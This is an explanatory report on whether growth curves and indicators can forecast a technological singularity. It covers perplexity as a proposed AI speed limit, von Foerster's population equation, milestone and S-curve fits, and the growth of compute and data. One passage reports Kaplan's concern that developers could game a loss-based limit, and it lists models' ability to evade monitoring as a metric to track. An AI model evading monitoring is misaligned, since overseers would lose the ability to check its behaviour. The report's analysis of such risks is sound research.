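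The measure has done well where MMLU failed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many tests have become obsolete, and that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, called it a natural metric to track and to set limits around, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

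Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), explains.

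The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond to a limit on loss. According to 凤凰网科技, he thinks a developer could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as strong. A company that uses loss only to guide its own research has no reason to do this. A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would track loss together with the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

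In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At fixed perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. His result supports Kaplan's first objection, but also suggests that perplexity captures a large part of what makes models better.

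Anyone who watched only OpenAI's perplexity curve might have wrongly concluded that AI had stalled. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights.

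*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on how confident the model is. For example, one model might get 90% of yes-or-no questions right but always give its answer a probability of 99.9%, while another gets only 80% right and gives its answers a probability of 80%. The more accurate model has a perplexity of about 2.0, because its confident mistakes greatly increase it, while the less accurate one has a lower perplexity of about 1.65.

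Perplexity is hard to use as evidence that a singularity is near because no one knows its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a given value would be if a singularity were near than if it were not. Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The scale has no mark for human ability, so it is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people, and it has no mark for the ability to automate research. Ordinary progress also lowers perplexity. Unless someone names a value that would be much more likely with a singularity near, a new low is about as strong evidence as another test record.

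### If a singularity gives no warning

Watching indicators might seem pointless if a hard takeoff can come without obvious precursors, as Vinge thought it might.

To see how much this objection matters, suppose the observer's 20% in the earlier example is split equally between a gradual singularity and a sudden one. The automated laboratory has a 0.6 probability of appearing before a gradual singularity, but only 0.1 before a sudden one, the same as with no singularity. If it doesn't appear, the total probability of a singularity falls from 20% to about 15%, instead of to 10% as in the table. The probability of a gradual singularity falls from 10% to just under 5%, while that of a sudden one rises from 10% to nearly 11%.

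So the objection applies only to sudden singularities, not gradual ones. If a sudden takeoff would produce no early signs, then no early signs can support the hypothesis that one is coming. The case for it has to rest on theory, such as an account of how fast a machine could improve itself.

Vinge compared the precursors of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. Avalanche forecasters can judge from the state of the snow that a slope is dangerous, even though they cannot say when it will slide. Something similar may be possible with AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends carefully tracking generation time, which is how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next, because it strongly affects how an explosion would unfold. A short and shrinking generation time would show that a fast takeoff had become easier, but not when one would happen.

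### Models that the public cannot test

Public data also lag behind because AI companies do not release their strongest models. For example, OpenAI's perplexity chart includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that the companies also hold the data for many of the most informative indicators, including how many experiments AI agents run and how much of the code they write.

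An observer could correct for a constant lag in the data if the growth rate were steady, but if the growth rate is rising, a one-year delay hides a larger and larger share of progress. In the invented table of growth curves near the start of this report, someone with year-old figures for the exponential quantity is always about 7% behind. For the hyperbolic quantity, the same person sees 182 instead of 200 in year 10, and 1,000 instead of 2,000 in year 19.

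The companies propose to disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The company also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since included evaluators with "employee-like access" among his proposed principles for AI legislation (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

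METR could freely publish the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check those conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant, even though they could see the figures.

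## Can the shape of a growth curve reveal a coming singularity?

Since 1960, several researchers have tried to calculate the date of a singularity from the shape of a single long growth curve. The most famous of these dates, 13 November 2026, passed with the world's population just above 8 billion. A growth curve can show whether growth is speeding up, and the mathematics for calculating a date from that acceleration is sound. But the date depends on small features of the curve that can rarely be determined from the data, which often fit a curve that levels off about as well as one that goes to infinity.

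### How a growth rate becomes a date

Suppose that a quantity x grows according to the equation

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε)

where k is a positive constant. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^ε. If ε is 0, the rate is always k, so growth is exponential and the doubling time stays at (ln 2)/k. If ε is above 0, the rate rises as x grows, and x reaches infinity at a finite date. The derivation takes three steps.

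1. Divide both sides by x^(1+ε), which gives x^−(1+ε) dx = k dt.
2. Integrate from time 0, when x has the value x₀. The result is (x₀^−ε − x^−ε)/ε = kt.
3. Rearrange this as x^−ε = x₀^−ε − εkt.

The right-hand side falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at time T = 1/(εk·x₀^ε). The left-hand side, 1/x^ε, approaches zero only as x goes to infinity, so T is the date of the blow-up. The initial growth rate, g, equals k·x₀^ε, so T = 1/(εg).

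A quantity growing at 5% a year with an ε of 1 therefore reaches infinity in 20 years. With an ε of 0.1 it takes 200 years, and with 0.01 it takes 2,000. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, correctly stress that any positive ε, however small, produces a singularity, but a small ε can put the date too far away to matter.

When ε is 1, the solution is x = C/(T − t), where T − t is the time remaining. x doubles when the time remaining halves, so each doubling takes half the time that is left. With 40 years to go, the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after it 10, then 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 40 years.

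One reason to expect a positive ε in some cases is that population and invention can reinforce each other. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, which Sandberg describes, technology grows in proportion to both population and existing technology, and output per person stays at subsistence level. Population growth is therefore proportional to the square of the population, which is an ε of 1. Economists who model the growth of knowledge usually choose equations that rule out such explosions, because they consider infinite knowledge unrealistic. Sandberg objects that an equation need not hold forever to be useful. If he is right, the absence of explosions from standard economic models is weak evidence that none will happen.

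The logistic equation is dx/dt = r·x(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. Its relative growth rate, r(1 − x/K), falls linearly as x rises towards K. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) shows that subtracting a term in x² from the exponential equation produces an S-curve, while adding one produces a singularity.

### Telling the curves apart

One simple test based on these equations is to plot the percentage growth rate against the size of the quantity. A flat line means exponential growth, a falling line suggests a ceiling, and a rising line means faster-than-exponential growth. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) uses logarithmic scales for both, so that the slope of the line is ε. Yakovenko instead plots 1/x against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches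 zero at the singularity's projected date.

In the invented example below, all three quantities start at 100 and initially grow at 10% a year. The accelerating one has an ε of 0.25, so it reaches infinity after 1/(0.25 × 0.1) = 40 years. The logistic one has a ceiling of 10,000. Brackets show the growth rate at each moment.

| Year | Exponential | Accelerating | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
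| 5 | 165 (10%) | 171 (11.4%) | 165 (9.9%) |
| 10 | 272 (10%) | 316 (13.3%) | 270 (9.8%) |
| 20 | 739 (10%) | 1,600 (20%) | 708 (9.4%) |
| 30 | 2,009 (10%) | 25,600 (40%) | 1,730 (8.4%) |
| 40 | 5,460 (10%) | no finite value | 3,648 (6.4%) |

After five years the accelerating quantity is only 3.5% larger than the exponential one, but it is growing 14% faster. The acceleration therefore shows up sooner in the growth rate than in the size, but the growth rate is also more sensitive to errors. If each annual figure could be wrong by 3% in either direction, the growth from one year to the next could be wrong by about six percentage points, which is more than half the growth rate.

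The logistic quantity is even harder to recognise. After 20 years it is only 4% below the exponential one, because it has reached just 7% of its ceiling. A steady growth rate is therefore no evidence against a distant ceiling.

Estimates of the date are fragile too. If an observer at the start knew only that ε was between 0.15 and 0.35, the singularity could be anywhere from 29 to 67 years away. If the range included zero, there would be no latest date. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues warn that a fit made far from the singularity must have large errors in its parameters, even when the curve seems to match the data very well.

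Comparing a hyperbola with an exponential can also be unfair if one is fitted to the raw figures and the other to their logarithms. Fitting to the raw figures gives most weight to the latest and largest values, while fitting to the logarithms treats a 10% error the same at any size. This difference in method may determine which curve appears to fit better.

### The population that was due to reach infinity

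Von Foerster and colleagues theorized that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and work together. Biologists had fitted logistic curves to fruit flies in milk bottles, where more flies mean more competition for food. The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years and fitted a curve to them, estimating its date, exponent and scale. The exponent corresponded to an ε of almost exactly 1, and the date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The population estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average.

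The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

The formula is easy to check because each doubling should take half the remaining time. Johansen and Sornette list the year in which the population reached each billion up to six, and Yakovenko gives 8.06 billion for 2023.

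| Doubling | Years left at the start | Predicted years to double | Actual years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion, from 1804 | 223 | 111 | 123 |
| 2 to 4 billion, from 1927 | 100 | 50 | 47 |
| 3 to 6 billion, from 1960 | 67 | 33 | 39 |
| 4 to 8 billion, from 1974 | 53 | 26 | about 48 |

Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, according to the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026.

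Anyone who tracked the growth rate could have seen the formula fail well over a decade before the total population showed it. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections were relatively accurate until about 1993. But according to Johansen and Sornette, the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1970, when it should have kept rising. Between 1987 and 1999 the population grew by about 1.5% a year, roughly half of the 2.9% that the formula required in 1993. The total still looked right in 1993 because the population had earlier been above the curve, reaching 4 billion in 1974 when the formula gave only 3.5 billion.

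Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but not of the whole paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some limits to intervene. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

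Yakovenko's longer record, which starts in 10,000 BCE, also casts doubt on the 1960 claim by von Foerster and colleagues that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted the date to within 110 years. In Yakovenko's fit, the data up to 1700 point to a singularity in the year 3130, eleven centuries too late. Growth then became much faster, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the data from 1700 to 2000 point to 2030. After 2000 the population departed from that curve too. The same series has therefore given dates more than a thousand years apart, depending on where the fit stops. Yakovenko now expects the population to peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion, but this too is extrapolated from a fitted curve.

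Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues hope that AI will follow the same course. They treat human population growth as a model for the growth of AI, and conclude that constraints within the system can prevent a singularity in both. Population history does show that a hyperbolic trend can last for centuries and still end without a singularity. But if population growth slowed because parents wanted smaller families, we can infer little about AI from it unless something similar slows AI's growth.

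### Markets, output and a date around 2052

Johansen and Sornette extended the search from population to world output and stock market indices. Fitting the formula directly gave poor results because many dates matched the data almost equally well. For population, curves with the singularity fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all fit acceptably. When they estimated the date from the data instead, a simple accelerating curve gave 2078 for population and about 2068 for the Dow Jones index.

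Johansen and Sornette added waves to the curve to narrow the range. The waves become shorter by a constant factor as the date approaches, a pattern that physicists have found in materials about to break. With the waves, the best fit for population gave 2056 and the second-best gave 2079. They repeated the fit on trimmed and extended versions of the data and settled on 2052, give or take ten years. The result from the version that ended in 1970 did not match the rest. A similar fit to the Dow gave 2053.

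The agreement between population and share prices is less impressive than it looks, because adding waves to a formula gives it more adjustable parameters and the population series had very few points. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of the fits because some of their parameter values lay outside the range expected from earlier work on market crashes. They forecast that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and has not come near 100,000.

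They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970 and did not think this refuted their theory. They argued that real systems never reach infinity because friction and limited size round off the peak, just as a coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. On this view, the slowdown is a sign that humanity has already entered the transition. The argument is physically reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because if both acceleration and slowing fit a coming singularity, neither is strong evidence for one.

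The transition they had in mind also need not involve superhuman machines. The possible futures they describe include a severe recession, an economy in balance with nature and the colonisation of other planets.

According to Johansen and Sornette, Hanson instead described the history of world output as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. He also found that a single curve reaching infinity in 2050 fitted reasonably well, with bumps at the transitions. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) likewise describes world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a single hyperbola, in which output varies with the inverse square of the time left before the curve reaches infinity.

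On a hyperbola, growth keeps accelerating towards a fixed date, whereas with separate exponentials the growth rate stays flat for a long time, jumps when a new way of life takes over, and then stays flat again. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about twenty years, so another hundredfold jump in the growth rate would cut that to about ten weeks. That would be an economic singularity by most standards, but nothing would become infinite. The growth rate before a jump would give no sign of it, and with only two jumps in the record, nobody can say much about when a third would come, or whether it will.

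### Counting milestones

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster of a singularity, which he expects in 2045. As Sandberg explains Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", better methods help people find still better ones, so progress is exponential, and success attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. The growth rate of such a curve keeps rising, but the curve is finite at every date, so a rising rate is not enough to produce a mathematical singularity. The rate must also rise fast enough with size, as it does for any positive ε in the equation above.

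In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil charted 28 milestones as part of his evidence. They run from the Big Bang to recent technology such as the internet, and the gaps between them shrink over time. The forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled them from thirteen sources and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), he explains that he treated all the milestones as equally important and took the complexity added by each as 1 divided by the time until the next. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. Both matched about equally well, except that the exponential was too high at the last point.

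On the runaway trend, five more milestones should have arrived in about 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis reports that none did. The logistic curve puts the next two milestones in about 2033 and 2078. Modis concludes that the pace of change is at its peak and will soon decline.

Modis calls the runaway trend exponential, but he plotted it against milestone number, not the year. In calendar time, each gap between milestones on that trend is a little less than half the one before, much like the doubling times of a hyperbola. Infinitely many milestones would therefore have arrived by about 2022. They did not, so that extrapolation has failed. Kurzweil's date of 2045 also rests on other trends, which this failure does not refute.

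Modis's count depends on a subjective choice of milestones. He accepts that the past 25 years brought many smaller ones, but none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Another judge might include the large language models that became prominent after 2020. That would still leave four fewer milestones than the runaway trend requires, but it would also put the next milestone about a decade ahead of Modis's logistic forecast. People may need decades to recognise a turning point, so any list could omit recent ones. However, people also remember more of the recent past and may split it into more events, which would inflate the recent count. The test would be fairer if judges who did not know either forecast chose the milestones.

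### S-curves for AI

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), Jin, Ni and colleagues counted AI systems instead of milestones. They modelled the cumulative number of well-known systems from 1950 to 2023 as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of AI, with each new wave starting before the last has finished. The three waves grow fastest around 1957, 1993 and mid-2024, and level off at about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. They expect the current wave to fade in 2035–2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future. A separate fit to AI papers on the preprint server arXiv gave similar dates.

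The stacked curves fitted far better than a single exponential, and Jin and colleagues treat this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. But they also tested a wavy curve of the type Johansen and Sornette used, which heads for a singularity, and it did almost as well on the total count. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the stacked curves got 168.6 and the wavy curve 168.9. The wavy curve had larger percentage errors and was clearly worse for academic systems alone, but for the total, the score gives little reason to prefer a curve with a ceiling over one with a singularity.

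The year 2026 is too early for a good test. The fitted values imply about 96 new systems a year at the 2024 peak, 89 by late 2026 and fewer than 30 by 2035. Random variation could easily hide the small drop between 2024 and 2026. The forecasts for individual fields predict larger changes. For papers on language, the fitted curve peaks in 2022 and implies a fall of almost two-thirds in the yearly number by late 2026, so a count of this year's papers would be a much stronger test.

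Even an accurate forecast of these counts would be a poor measure of AI's ability. The number of systems would fall if a company replaced ten modest systems with one very powerful one, and the number of papers could fall because companies publish less. Neither decline would show that AI was improving more slowly.

Both Modis and Jin et al. found that the turning point was almost exactly where their data ended. Modis's logistic curve is 50.1% complete at his last milestone, and Jin et al.'s third wave peaks within about a year of their last figures. When growth has not yet clearly slowed, the data contain little information about the ceiling, so a fitted midpoint near the end of the data is suspect, although both may have been writing at a real turning point.

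*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay that replies to S-curve arguments, suggests that if forecasters know only how long a trend has lasted, their best guess is that it will last about that long again, because the present is probably not near the very beginning or end. Jin and colleagues date the start of the current wave to about 2009. Applied in 2023, when their data end, the rule gives 2037, in the middle of their range for the end of the wave. The dates agree because a logistic curve is symmetrical. If its midpoint is near the end of the data, the second half must take about as long as the first. The elaborate fit therefore adds little to the simple rule, which allows for a wide range of other dates.

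### A singularity on a Tuesday

In early 2026 Cam Pedersen published a half-joking essay, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, that fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress: scores on the MMLU test, the number of tokens a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of arXiv papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Fitting all five together gave no date, because the best match was always at the far edge of whatever period he searched. When he fitted each one separately, only the count of "emergent" papers curved towards a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. Straight lines fitted the other four better.

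After publication, a reader found three wrong MMLU scores. Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the MMLU scores didn't affect it. He concluded that machines are improving steadily while human excitement about them is accelerating.

Pedersen's point about excitement is fair, since a count of papers measures what researchers choose to write about. Jin and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the number of AI papers, and Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to a narrower set of them. But the four straight lines do not show that machines improve at a constant rate. MMLU scores have a ceiling, so they could never follow a hyperbola for long. The Copilot series has only two points, which a hyperbola of this type could also fit perfectly. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so his straight line represents exponential growth. If the time between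 releases shrank linearly, it would reach zero on a definite date, and the number of releases per year would follow a hyperbola.

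## Is the capacity to process data growing faster than the data?

Computing power has grown much faster than stored data for as long as both have been measured. From 1986 to 2007, general-purpose computing power grew by about 58% a year and stored data by about 23%. The computing power of AI chips has more than tripled each year since 2022. One of Vinge's signs against a singularity was that people would fill very large databases but lack the software to exploit them. Faster hardware makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a computer that could analyse a database may be used for something else.

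### Counting the world's information

"Data volume" can mean the data that people and machines create in a year, the data they store, the data they transmit, or the computation they perform. A video call creates and transmits a lot of data but usually stores none. A popular film takes up little storage, but streaming services transmit it millions of times. The growth rate of one of these quantities is therefore weak evidence of how fast the others are growing.

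Hilbert and López (2011) give the best count of the last three in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They tracked 60 technologies, including books, vinyl records, X-ray films, hard disks and mobile phones. For each one, they multiplied the number of devices in the world by the average performance of a device, using more than 1,100 sources. They then converted storage and communication into "optimally compressed" bytes, the size the content would have under the best compression possible in 2007. Without this step, a badly compressed file would count as more information than a well-compressed copy of the same file.

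The three totals measure slightly different things. Hilbert (2014) explains that the storage total assumes that every device is full and the computing total assumes that every computer runs all the time, while the communication total covers only what people sent. The first two are capacities, and nobody knows how much of that capacity people used.

By this count, the world in 2007 could store 290 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes) and carry out 6.4 billion billion instructions a second on general-purpose computers. Two-way communication, such as telephone and internet traffic, had grown by 28% a year since 1986, while broadcasting had grown by 6% a year, about as fast as the world economy.

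### Computation per stored byte

If computing power grows by 58% a year and storage by 23%, computation per stored byte grows by a factor of 1.58/1.23, or about 1.285, each year, and doubles about every 2.8 years (ln 2/ln 1.285). *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) later revised the growth rates to 61% and 25%, which leaves the doubling time almost unchanged. The world's general-purpose computers together would have needed almost two and a half hours to carry out one instruction per stored byte in 1986, and less than a minute in 2007.

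Hilbert also broke the revised growth rates into seven-year periods. The last row of the table follows from the rows for storage and computing.

| Annual growth | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | 29% | 19% | 28% | 25% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 8% | 25% | 56% | 28% |
| General-purpose computing | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
| Years for computation per stored byte to double | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

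The doubling times in the last row shrank and then lengthened again. If growth had been hyperbolic, they would have kept shrinking.

The growth rate of telecommunication rose in every period, and Hilbert traced the rise to a series of ordinary causes. The switch from analog to digital telephone networks brought better compression, then hundreds of millions of people bought mobile phones, and after 2000 broadband gave each subscriber a faster connection. The digital share of telecommunication rose from 20% in 1986 to 98% in 2000. Anyone who had fitted an accelerating curve to this series in 2007 would have been extrapolating from that shift, which can happen only once.

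The result also depends heavily on which computers are counted. Hilbert and López separately counted chips that do one job inside another device, such as microwave oven controllers and graphics chips. The computing power of these chips grew by 86% a year, and the general-purpose share of all computing power fell from 41% to 3%. With every chip included, computation per stored byte doubled about every 1.9 years.

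Graphics chips already supplied most of the world's computing power in 2007, and today's AI chips descend from them. There was a good reason to leave them out at the time, since drawing a computer game doesn't help analyse a database. But an observer who tracked only general-purpose computers would have missed the hardware that mattered most to AI.

### The figures since 2007

Most writers quote IDC, a market-research company, for data volume in more recent years. EMC, which made storage equipment, sponsored some of IDC's early reports on the "digital universe". In 2021 IDC estimated that the world had created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020 (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes), and that less than 2% of this was kept into 2021. The rest was temporary, such as streamed film data that a television discards as it plays. IDC put the world's installed storage at 6.7 zettabytes and expected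 it to grow by about 19% a year until 2025, while the amount of data created would grow by 23% a year.

These growth rates give about 181 zettabytes of data created in 2025 and about 16 zettabytes of storage. The first number is a forecast from 2021, though articles often present it as a measurement. IDC's customers include companies that sell storage, which benefit from high estimates. The estimates may still be right, but they deserve less confidence than a count whose method and sources are public.

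The estimates of AI computing power come from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its methods. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips from company revenue, prices, disclosures and press reports, and calculates their computing power from each chip's rated peak speed. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two.

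By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Annual growth | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data created or copied | 181 zettabytes in 2025 | 23% | Vendor's forecast from 2021 |
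| Installed storage | 16 zettabytes in 2025 | 19% | Vendor's forecast from 2021 |
| AI computing power sold | 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | about 200% | Independent estimate from sales data |

If AI computing power triples in a year while storage grows by 19%, AI computation per stored byte doubles about every nine months, compared with 2.8 years for general-purpose computing before 2007. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the world's total computing power has almost certainly grown more slowly than that of AI chips, its newest and fastest-growing part. A new technology nearly always grows faster than the whole it belongs to. Digital storage, for example, grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, when it was replacing paper and tape, but all storage together grew by only 25%.

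Growth in AI computing power is also slowing. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimated that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the amount companies add each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, that amount was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

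When annual additions grow at a steady rate, the total's growth rate gradually approaches that rate. The total tripled to 20 million in 2025, so about 13 million were new that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, another 33 million will bring the total to about 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 figure. If they grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the total will grow just under 2.6-fold. These rates are still extraordinary, but they are falling toward a constant 2.5-fold a year, which is exponential growth, whereas hyperbolic growth would require them to rise.

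The result here also depends on the unit. Peak speed, the usual measure of computing capacity, leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when an AI agent works through a long task. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for such tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by peak speed grew 2.6-fold.

Computing capacity can grow through more devices or better ones. In Hilbert's breakdown of general-purpose computing before 2007, the number of devices grew by 8% a year and the performance of each by 49%, so most of the growth came from better hardware. The number of devices matters more for AI chips. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If additions to capacity are growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of new chips must be growing almost 1.6-fold as well. In the third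 quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's AI chips as in the quarter before, and most of the increase came from shipping about 65% more of them. Growth therefore depends much more on rising spending than it did before 2007, and would slow sooner if buyers lost interest.

### Stored and never analysed

Most stored data probably go unread. In a 2014 study for EMC, IDC estimated that 22% of the data in the digital universe would be useful if analysed, and that people had analysed less than 5% of that useful portion. These figures imply that people had analysed about 1% of all data. The estimate is old, and EMC, which sponsored the study, sold equipment for analysing data.

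A low percentage is also less alarming than it sounds, because much of what people store is backups, duplicates, and films kept for watching. People lose no insight by leaving a spare copy of a database unanalysed. If they make more copies, the share they analyse falls even though they learn as much as before.

*Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data* (Makarenko, 2011) gives a more pessimistic figure, predicting that the world would actively use no more than 10% of its digital data in 2025. Makarenko estimated this share without observing actual use, by taking the data produced in a year as a lower estimate of the data in use that year and dividing it by all the digital data ever produced.

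This ratio depends only on how fast production grows, not on how much of the data people read. For a quantity growing exponentially at a continuous rate r, one year's production divided by everything produced so far equals r. Makarenko's ratio stays close to 45.14% for about 90 years because the growth constant in his formula is 0.4514. It then falls to 10% by 2025 because the formula makes production level off.

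How people use AI chips is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Part of the rest runs recommender systems, which analyse records of what people watch and click to choose the next post or advertisement. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its AI computing power for such systems in mid-2025. So companies analyse some very large databases thoroughly for commercial purposes. Vinge was more concerned with scientific databases, where an unread entry might hold a discovery.

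### Protein sequences and protein structures

Vinge suspected that biology's databases would grow faster than analysts' ability to process them. This can be tested with protein data, because biologists have long kept public counts of both the raw data and one important step in analysing them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA. Finding the shape used to require an experiment, such as firing X-rays through a crystal of the protein, and could take months or years for a single protein.

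When Vinge spoke in 2007, the main public databases held about 5 million protein sequences and fewer than 50,000 experimental structures (roughly 100 sequences per structure). By 2021 they held more than 200 million sequences and about 180,000 structures (more than 1,100 per structure). Many structures were of the same proteins, so the true gap was wider. Vinge's suspicion was correct for those fourteen years, as the backlog kept growing.

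Google DeepMind closed most of the gap in about a year. Its researchers had trained a program, AlphaFold, on the experimental structures to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. In July 2021 they released about 350,000 predictions, including nearly every human protein, and a year later they had more than 200 million. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts the predictions, classed about 35% as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many purposes. If we count only the highly accurate ones, the number of proteins with a good structure rose from under 200,000 to about 75 million.

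An observer who extrapolated the backlog of unsolved proteins in 2020 would have been badly wrong. The size of the backlog did not indicate how close a solution was, because the solution depended on the structures that experimenters had already solved, rather than on working through the rest one at a time. The solved structures were far fewer, but there were now enough of them to learn from.

Since AlphaFold, some of the backlog in protein analysis has moved from finding structures to finding functions, because a structure rarely shows by itself what a protein does in a living cell or which drug would change its behaviour. About a fifth of AlphaFold's predictions were also too uncertain for most uses. Biologists who sequence the microbes in soil and seawater have found billions of further proteins, most of which nobody has studied.

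The case counts against Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, because the software for using the stored data did improve. It is weaker evidence for a singularity, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that ordinary progress could well have produced. Tools that can do many kinds of analysis would be stronger evidence. Biologists now acknowledge using large language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They use the models for reading the literature, writing and coding, which are among the tasks that limit how much data a laboratory can process.

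### Running out of human writing

Developers of language models have the opposite problem, because they may run out of text to train on. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it up between 2026 and 2032.

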